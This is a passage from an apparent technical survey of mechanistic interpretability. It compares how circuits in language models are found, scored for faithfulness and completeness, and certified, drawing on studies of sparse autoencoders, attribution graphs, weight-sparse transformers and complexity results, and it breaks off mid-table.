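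Circuit size also affects the study's median overlap between pairs of circuits, which is 4%. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 1,000 has an overlap of only 1%. The number of circuits of each size implies that in 47% of all pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other. The overlap in these pairs could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one. The median therefore doesn't show that circuits of similar size share almost no edges.

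No single setting accounts for the conflicts. Using the same metric reduces them most, but 59.4% of pairs still conflict, and with the same ablation 70.1% do. Using the same sample of prompts makes almost no difference. This is compatible with the variance analysis of EAP-IG, because many individual edges can change while a statement about early or late layers stays the same.

### Why the two studies disagree

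Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are functionally interchangeable, and Mahale concludes that the circuits in the grid are not. Mahale's argument is that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits from the grid agreed on 60.3% of sentences on average, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. To find out how much of this is coincidence, Mahale used Cohen's kappa,

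κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The result was 0.015.

When circuits are accurate, kappa is sensitive to a handful of errors. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 sentences right and five wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be right 0.95² = 90.25% of the time and both wrong 0.05² = 0.25% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 90.5%. Kappa then depends entirely on how many errors the two circuits share.

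| Errors in common | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

Two circuits that each answer correctly on 90 of 100 sentences can thus have a kappa below zero. A low kappa shows that they fail on different sentences, but not whether they work the same way on the sentences that both get right. An isolated circuit's failures may also come from the corrupted values around it.

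In models above 70 million parameters, pairs of Makou and colleagues' circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band and only 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands. By Mahale's standard, these circuits would not be interchangeable either. The high raw agreement isn't strong evidence that they are, since two unrelated circuits that are each right 92% of the time would agree on 85% of examples. The case for interchangeability depends on the transfer tests and the shared core.

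The two pools of circuits also differ in quality. Makou and colleagues' circuits for the four larger models were right about 80% to 97% of the time on a task where the answer could be any token in the vocabulary. In Mahale's grid, average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and a third of the circuits had only 10 edges. A circuit that chooses between two names with 51% accuracy is barely better than chance. Two such circuits will have a kappa near zero because neither does the task, so the low kappa isn't evidence that the task has several mechanisms.

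The conclusions are compatible if each is limited to what was tested. With one method and one set of settings, changing the words changes many edges but hardly changes what the circuit can do. With many methods and settings, the circuits can differ so much in size, location and accuracy that a claim based on one of them is unreliable. To find out whether the good circuits in the grid are interchangeable, one could select those of similar size with an accuracy above, say, 90% and run the transfer and core tests on them. *Explanation Multiplicity* does not report such a test.

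### How researchers compare circuits

Even for the same circuits, the measured overlap depends on what researchers count. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a model trained with 75% of its weights kept at zero. For each circuit, they ranked the attention heads by how many of their connections were selected and took the top ten.

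The two models' lists had an overlap of 0.666, but this is not good evidence of a shared mechanism because it depended on how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program took tied heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

They also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer and type of component. The overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline that took the scores into account. Repeating the extraction on a single model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse model, random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap of 0.8, the threshold that Méloux and colleagues suggest, can therefore be close to chance when there are few groups to choose from,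 though it would be far above chance for circuits of a few hundred edges in GPT-2 small. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting any overlap with the tie-breaking rule, a random baseline, the type of graph and the threshold used for extraction.

Other claims about the same models were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning and ranked them by the size of the resulting circuits. For each type of circuit, two versions of the extraction gave the same ranking. They also identified components that appear in the circuit for proofs combining several rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. In the sparse model, ablating these components reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%.

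## Circuits made of features or neurons, and models trained to be sparse

Attention heads, MLPs and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. The common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron contributes to many concepts. Researchers have tried to get smaller and clearer circuits by choosing other units or by training models in which this problem hardly arises, and both approaches affect what the three criteria measure.

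### Feature circuits and their error terms

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had learned. An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) · vᵢ + b + ε(x),

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on the current input, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. The error term ε(x) is whatever the features fail to capture. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, and the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance.

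Because the equation includes the error, it is exact, and features and errors can be treated as nodes in the model's graph without changing what the model computes. Marks and colleagues used the task of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "are" and "is" after "The parents". For each node, they estimated how much the model's preference between the verbs would change if the node took its value from the sentence with the other form of the subject, "The parent". They kept every node whose effect exceeded a threshold.

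They scored the result with the normalised faithfulness formula, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average at the same position in the sentence. They measured completeness by applying the same formula to the circuit's complement, so the ideal score is 0. They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different ones. The score therefore doesn't cover how the model first recognises the subject.

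Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the performance, while doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds. These results are averages, and some circuits were less faithful. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues chose a high threshold to get a circuit they could label by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

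The error terms complicate both scores. An error counts as one node, but it is a whole vector (512 numbers in this model), so it can carry far more information than a feature. A circuit that includes errors can therefore be faithful even when much of the computation runs through parts that nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors from their circuits severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be, while removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. Errors also make the completeness test harder to pass, because any error left in the complement might sustain the behaviour. Performance disappeared even with all the errors in place, so the evidence that these features are necessary is stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient.

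A feature circuit can also be useful without explaining everything. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They then ablated the features in the classifier's circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting professions rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

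### Circuits of ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* disputes the comparison that made neurons look much worse than features. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Marks and colleagues had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, whereas this paper uses the numbers between the two matrices. The nonlinear function acts on each of these numbers separately, so they are more likely to take on distinct roles than the output coordinates, which have no special status. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

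RelP, a better way of ranking neurons, closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes and gave noisy estimates in a deep model. RelP treats each nonlinear step as linear around the current input, so it needs only one backward pass. The researchers used RelP only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits on the unmodified model. On the agreement sentences, circuits of about 200 neurons were close to perfect on both faithfulness and completeness, about as good as SAE circuits of the same size. The neuron circuits also have no error terms, since neurons are parts of the model itself.

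These circuits have few neurons, but they leave the attention heads intact and can have many connections. Only MLP neurons are considered for removal, so the attention heads keep running, much as the MLPs did in Wang and colleagues' IOI experiments. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and pruned edges instead of nodes, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. A list of 200 neurons can therefore identify the neurons that matter without giving a readable account of how they interact.

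Turning a list of neurons into an explanation still takes human judgement. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or reversing the activations changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons would be sufficient without the other 234.

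### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for circuits in a substitute for the model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure.

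To explain one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for that prompt. They add an error node for the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original run. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly, however poor the features are, so matching the output is no longer evidence that the features are good.

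The explanation takes the form of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. The input to each feature is now a sum, so an edge's weight is simply what one node adds to another. Error nodes have no incoming edges. The researchers measure how much of the output they can trace back without ending at such a node. They take the absolute value of each weight and scale the weights so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled weights, then

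B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence of every node on every other along paths of all lengths.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

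Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. Then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the influence starts at the token, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67.

"Completeness" here means the share of influence that does not come through error nodes, with 1 as the best result. It is measured without knockouts, so a graph could score 1 and still leave out a backup that is inactive on the prompt. The original criterion, from Wang and colleagues, compares the circuit and the model after the same knockouts. Marks and colleagues measure what the model can do without the circuit, with 0 as the best result.

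On one prompt, a graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Before pruning, a graph can have millions of edges. When the researchers prune it, they count the removed nodes as errors, so the completeness score falls as the graph becomes easier to read. They give these figures for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym:

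| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Error nodes sometimes leave nearly all of a computation unexplained. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. The scores reflect this problem, but not what the method leaves out by fixing the attention patterns. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, even though choosing where to attend is the main thing an induction head does.

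### Whether the replacement works like the original

Because the corrected model matches the original's output by design, Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing some activations in both models and comparing the effects. They call the degree of agreement "mechanistic faithfulness". One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. A graph is a reasonable guide to which experiments to run on the original model, but a poor basis for predicting effects many layers later.

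Some of the discrepancy arises because a cross-layer feature can write to many layers at once, which shortens the graph by letting one feature stand in for a long chain of steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. This merging removes repetition, but if the original model passes the information back and forth between layers, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

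*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a transcoder can misrepresent how a toy model computes known logical functions. The transcoder replaced circuits with several successive steps by sums of one-step circuits, which produced the same outputs through a different computation. A forum version of the same work reports that common sparsity penalties encourage this substitution. The preference for few parts is meant to exclude what the model doesn't need, but in this case it excluded steps in the model's actual computation.

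A graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint review from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, whereas the graphs show a collection of features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder can "shatter" the helix into these separate features because it is trained to preserve information, not geometry.

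### Models with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models whose own connections are sparse, instead of approximating an ordinary model with sparse features. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many channels.

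They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a string. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few individual neurons and channels as possible while reaching a target loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining neurons and channels are the circuit's nodes, and the nonzero weights between them are its edges.

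This target defines a good circuit by how well it does the task, not by how closely it matches the model. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores after pruning, so the circuit is not quite a subgraph of the model. They write that it is unclear whether this adjustment is "principled to do in general".

They replaced each removed node's activation with its average over all the training text, not just the task. This makes a circuit include more than activation patching would. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them leaves information about the name in place, and a search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Averaging over general code removes that information, so the circuit has to include that part.

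At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Ablating a circuit in the sparse model severely harmed the model's performance on the task, which is evidence that the circuit is necessary. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP produces one signal that shows where the opening quotation mark is and another that shows its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

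Circuits for harder tasks are less tidy. In the circuit that determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. To describe this circuit briefly, Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. This amounts to merging nodes, which can change whether a circuit counts as minimal. They warn that it can also hide superposition, and they checked separately that the parts they removed were redundant.

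If the model averages over the text, as the account claims, a longer list should dilute the signal. Pruning alone could not have given this prediction. When nested lists were long, the unpruned model did start to close them with too few brackets. This is better evidence that the model uses the mechanism than a low loss after pruning, because the test involved no ablation.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are fastest on solid blocks of numbers. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts code better. However, Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits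 interpretable, and they do not expect sparse models to match the abilities of the best dense ones.

The circuits also fall short of the causal scrubbing standard. Gao and colleagues found that irrelevant nodes were much harder to replace with their values on other inputs than with averages, and that activations with the same supposed meaning were interchangeable for only some tasks.

### Pruned circuits that the model does not use

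In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the study on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third only some did. Drori then checked whether the pruned circuits worked the same way as the models they came from.

As a check, Drori tested pruning on a task that no model had learned. After prompts such as "when Rita went home", the right answer is normally "she", but Drori changed it to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the difference in size is somewhat informative. But if pruning can find a circuit for a nonsensical behaviour, a small, accurate circuit is weak evidence that the model contains a mechanism for the behaviour.

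Other checks compared the same parts before and after pruning. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every word, and it passed on the right information only because pruning had kept channels that were nearly inactive on everything except names. In another circuit, a node that responded to male names in the original model responded to female names, with the opposite sign, after pruning. A label based on the pruned circuit would therefore misdescribe the original model.

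The clearest failure was on new inputs. In a simplified IOI task, the model chooses "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. Only the first rule works if both are men or both are women. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On sentences with two men or two women, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the resulting circuits gave it a probability near zero, as one would expect if they reversed the second person's gender.

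These results don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori mostly used zero ablation, which gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation did. With mean ablation, even the pronoun task needed around 100 nodes. Drori thinks in hindsight that those larger circuits may have been more faithful. The normalisation before the output, which amplifies the weak signal that remains after pruning, may also be part of the problem. Holding the normalisation at its original strength made circuits much larger, but it improved their behaviour on the new sentences in one model and worsened it in another.

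A commenter on the post suggests keeping the circuit but ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the rest of the network, so that pruning can't rely on errors that happen to cancel. The commenter suspects the recent circuits made of neurons have the same weakness, though nobody in the discussion had tested this.

### A model with few active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) left the weights dense and limited how many neurons can be active. Its five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, of which only the eight most active at each token have any effect. Given short descriptions of these neurons, another language model predicted which texts activate them with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of a dense model that predicted text equally well.

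They searched for a circuit for each of 16 prompts, adding neurons until the circuit alone gave the right word at least 95% of its original probability. The faithfulness score F is the word's probability with all neurons outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its original probability. The completeness score C is the same ratio with the circuit's neurons set to zero instead, so lower is better. Fifteen of the circuits reached the 95% target within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. The table shows five of these circuits at the size where they reached the target.

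| Prompt ends with | Right word | Neurons | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "felt much" | better | 10 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| "looking for something to" | eat | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| "opened the book and started to" | read | 10 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| "looked in the" | mirror | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| "ran out the" | door | 49 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror", but without them the model still gives the word about 90% of its usual probability. Other neurons can evidently produce it too, just as either input of an OR gate can turn on the output. Ablating circuits of these sizes left more than half of the word's probability in four of the 15 cases and at most a fifth in nine. Interpretable neurons make it easier to say what a circuit does, but a faithful circuit made of them can still miss a large part of what supports the answer.

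The circuits are also small partly because of the set-up. At most 40 neurons are active at any token, so for a ten-token prompt the search chooses from at most 400 activations rather than from all 40,960 neurons. Sparse activation also weakens the comparison with random neurons. Korznikov and colleagues report that ablating 11 random neurons leaves the probability of "eat" almost unchanged, but 11 neurons drawn from the whole model would usually include none that were active. Random sets of active neurons would be a better test. Because each circuit explains a single prompt, the experiment doesn't show whether the same neurons handle similar sentences.

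### What carries over to ordinary models

A circuit of neurons in Llama is a claim about an ordinary model, but circuits from replacement models and specially trained models need a further argument that they tell us about ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues tested part of that argument by training a transcoder and an SAE on a layer of their sparse model, where the correct units are known. The best matches to the true output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder came closer, but neither method fully recovered the features, even though the assumption of sparse features was exactly true in this model.

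They also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same layer. About 20 dense neurons carried 80% of the signal of each sparse neuron, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its signal from about 150 sparse ones. This fits the theory of superposition and suggests that a mechanism with a few clear parts in a sparse model may have many shared parts in a dense one. But an MLP trained to copy a sparse layer may be more orderly than one that learned from text alone. *The price of knowing how a network computes* found different circuits even in separate training runs of the same model, so sparse and dense models could well differ in more than how they spread out their features.

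Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could switch between the models partway through and still produce the dense model's output. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These two examples show that some features correspond across the models, but not that the dense model connects those features as the sparse model does. The researchers call the results preliminary.

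The bracket experiment is more direct evidence, because it needed no bridge. The sparse model's circuit implied that long lists would make that model close nested lists incorrectly. They did, and they also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may also average over the text, but they could lose track of a long list for other reasons. To test whether they average, one could look in a dense model for a signal that weakens as the list gets longer, then restore its strength and see whether the errors disappear.

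## What has been proved about finding and certifying circuits

Experiments on circuits always leave some subsets, prompts or settings untested. A theorem covers every case, but only under assumptions that a real model may not meet.

### Minimal and minimum circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how much computation it takes to find a circuit in a multilayer perceptron, where the units are single neurons. A circuit C is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network M when every other neuron is set to zero. This condition is faithfulness with no tolerance for error. A local circuit must satisfy C(x) = M(x) only for given inputs, and a global one for every possible input. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit in the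 network has fewer neurons.

A minimal circuit need not be minimum. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show this with a six-node network, but a four-node network is enough. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and its nodes are v₁ = b, v₂ = a, v₃ = a XOR b and v₄ = b. The network combines the nodes with XOR, and its output always equals b because the two a terms and two of the three b terms cancel.

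| Circuit | Output | Sufficient for all inputs | Minimal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| v₂ and v₃ | b | Yes | Yes | No |
| v₃ | a XOR b | No | No | No |
| All four | b | Yes | No | No |

Neither v₂ nor v₃ is sufficient alone, so the pair is minimal, but it is not the smallest sufficient circuit because v₁ is sufficient alone. The third circuit, v₃ alone, gives the right output only when a is 0, so it is sufficient locally, for those inputs, but not globally.

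The last row matters most in practice. As with the pair of cancelling constants, a search that removes one node at a time would keep all four nodes, although v₁ alone is enough.

### How hard the searches are

Adolfi and colleagues classify each question about circuits by its worst-case difficulty. These are the main results, where u and k are limits chosen by the researcher:

| Question | For a given input | For all inputs |
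|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a minimal one of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| What is a minimal one of any size? | Open | Open |
| What is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it cannot lose? | Polynomial time | Open |
| How many sufficient circuits of at most u neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
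| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, which is the usual standard for a tractable problem. NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. For the first question, the check is to run the proposed circuit on the input and compare the outputs. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so it has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is hard for that class and also belongs to it. coNP contains the problems for which a "no" answer is quick to check, e.g. given one set of neurons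 whose removal changes the output. #P covers problems of counting solutions. Chen and colleagues' subset-sum argument can show that several similar circuits exist, but counting them exactly is much harder.

Σ₂ᵖ covers questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, …?" Even checking one proposed circuit may require searching through the inputs. If the inputs are given, one can translate the question into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that has good solvers. No efficient translation is known for the version that covers all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere. The difference makes such failures unsurprising, but it doesn't predict which circuits will fail.

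Restricting the problem helps only in some cases. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if any faster-than-polynomial growth in running time comes from one quantity that can be kept small. The last question in the table is fixed-parameter tractable when asked about a given input, because trying every subset of H takes at most 2^|H| runs, about a million for 20 neurons, however large the network is. Most of the other problems are W[1]-hard for quantities such as the network's depth, its largest weight and the size of the circuit. This is evidence against an algorithm of this kind, so a shallow network does not guarantee an easy problem.

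Approximating a minimum circuit is also hard in several senses. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, ones that can be set to come within any chosen percentage of it, and three kinds that are allowed to fail occasionally. These results depend on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The percentage result alone does not rule out an efficient algorithm that guarantees a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

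### What a fast search can find

The tractable version of the problem is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. A binary search finds one. If the components are removed one by one, in any order, some single removal must break the circuit, because the full network works and the empty one does not. The search tests the halfway point, keeps the half in which the change occurs, and repeats.

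For the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. Testing each edge once, as ACDC does, takes 32,491. Repeating the passes until no remaining edge can be removed on its own could take up to around 500 million tests, and it might still be possible to remove two edges together.

The fast search can return more nodes than necessary. In the four-node network, if we remove v₄ first, then v₃, v₂ and v₁, the binary search finds that removing v₄ breaks the network and returns all four nodes, although one would be enough. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is also suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unnecessary parts, but is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general.

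It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. The theorems concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this, but satisfiability is also hard in theory, and solvers can often handle it in practice. Circuits that only have to match the model approximately might also be easier to find. The results carry over most directly to searches over neurons in a transformer's MLPs, and less directly to searches over attention heads.

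### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Researchers can test which algorithm a network carries out with interchange interventions, which replace values inside the network with those it computes on another input. Because a value may be spread over many neurons, they often first train an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They then swap the value of one of these variables and apply the inverse of φ to return to ordinary activations.

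Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, under five assumptions, that if φ can be any invertible function, each algorithm for the task has some φ that aligns the network perfectly with it.

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs one after another | True of text and digital images |
| Two different inputs never give a layer the same activations | Almost certain for untrained transformers with exact arithmetic |
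| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks |
| The network solves the task | Something researchers normally check first |

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since a layer's activations identify the input, φ can compute the value that the algorithm's step would have. After a swap, φ can select activations from which the rest of the network happens to produce the algorithm's answer. In effect, φ carries out the algorithm itself, while the network encodes the input and provides a way to reach each output.

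To see whether such maps can be learned, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. On an untrained network, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on the swaps. They also tried IOI with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm that records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps were perfect or nearly perfect for untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do IOI, so the experiment goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

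In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. A perfect score is uninformative without some restriction on the maps, but restricting them to linear ones assumes that models represent the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't.

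### Replies that limit the maps

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive account of computation, almost any physical system implements any program. The paper accepts this conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation, since a perfect map does let someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But it denies that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs, which requires limits on the map. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by judging sameness, the same account should predict how the child compares arrows.

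One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this reply. The learned map did poorly when the test sentences for IOI contained names that were not in the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other data.

Limiting φ to linear maps is not enough, because an invertible linear map can also join two unrelated parts of a model's representation, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves. The proof assumes that one direction in the activations separates the inputs into two classes, that another direction controls the output, and that the classes are far enough apart relative to their spread. The paper proves a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

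A two-number example shows how this works. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let s be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. Suppose s alone determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are". The map φ(g, s) = (g, s − g) is linear and invertible. For "the man", it gives (−1, 0). If we replace the first number with its value for "the woman", we get (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ turns back into g = 1 and s = 1. The model now outputs "are". Gender seems to control the verb only because the swap keeps s − g fixed, so changing g also changes s.

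Sutter and colleagues found such a map for gender and verb number in Pythia-1B. They also found one in Llama 3.1 8B for a more plausible hypothesis, that the model adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. Ablating the two dimensions used by this map lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% (± 0.13 points), so the map's dimensions may play a small part in the addition, and self-repair could hide a larger one. The geometry is better evidence that the map is spurious, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from the others was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

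### Certifying that a circuit stays faithful

A different group of proofs concerns particular circuits. Hadad and colleagues ask for a guarantee that a circuit stays close to its network over a whole region of inputs. With G for the full network and C for the circuit, the condition is

‖ f_C(z) − f_G(z) ‖ ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of the chosen inputs,

where everything outside C has a fixed value, such as zero. No number of samples can establish this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

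Hadad and colleagues use a neural network verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs instead of running the network at separate points. Verifiers normally handle one network at a time, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. The method can certify a given circuit or guide a search that removes a component only if the verifier certifies what is left.

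They compared this search with one that checked the same condition only on sampled inputs. The units were neurons for the MNIST handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that met the condition throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
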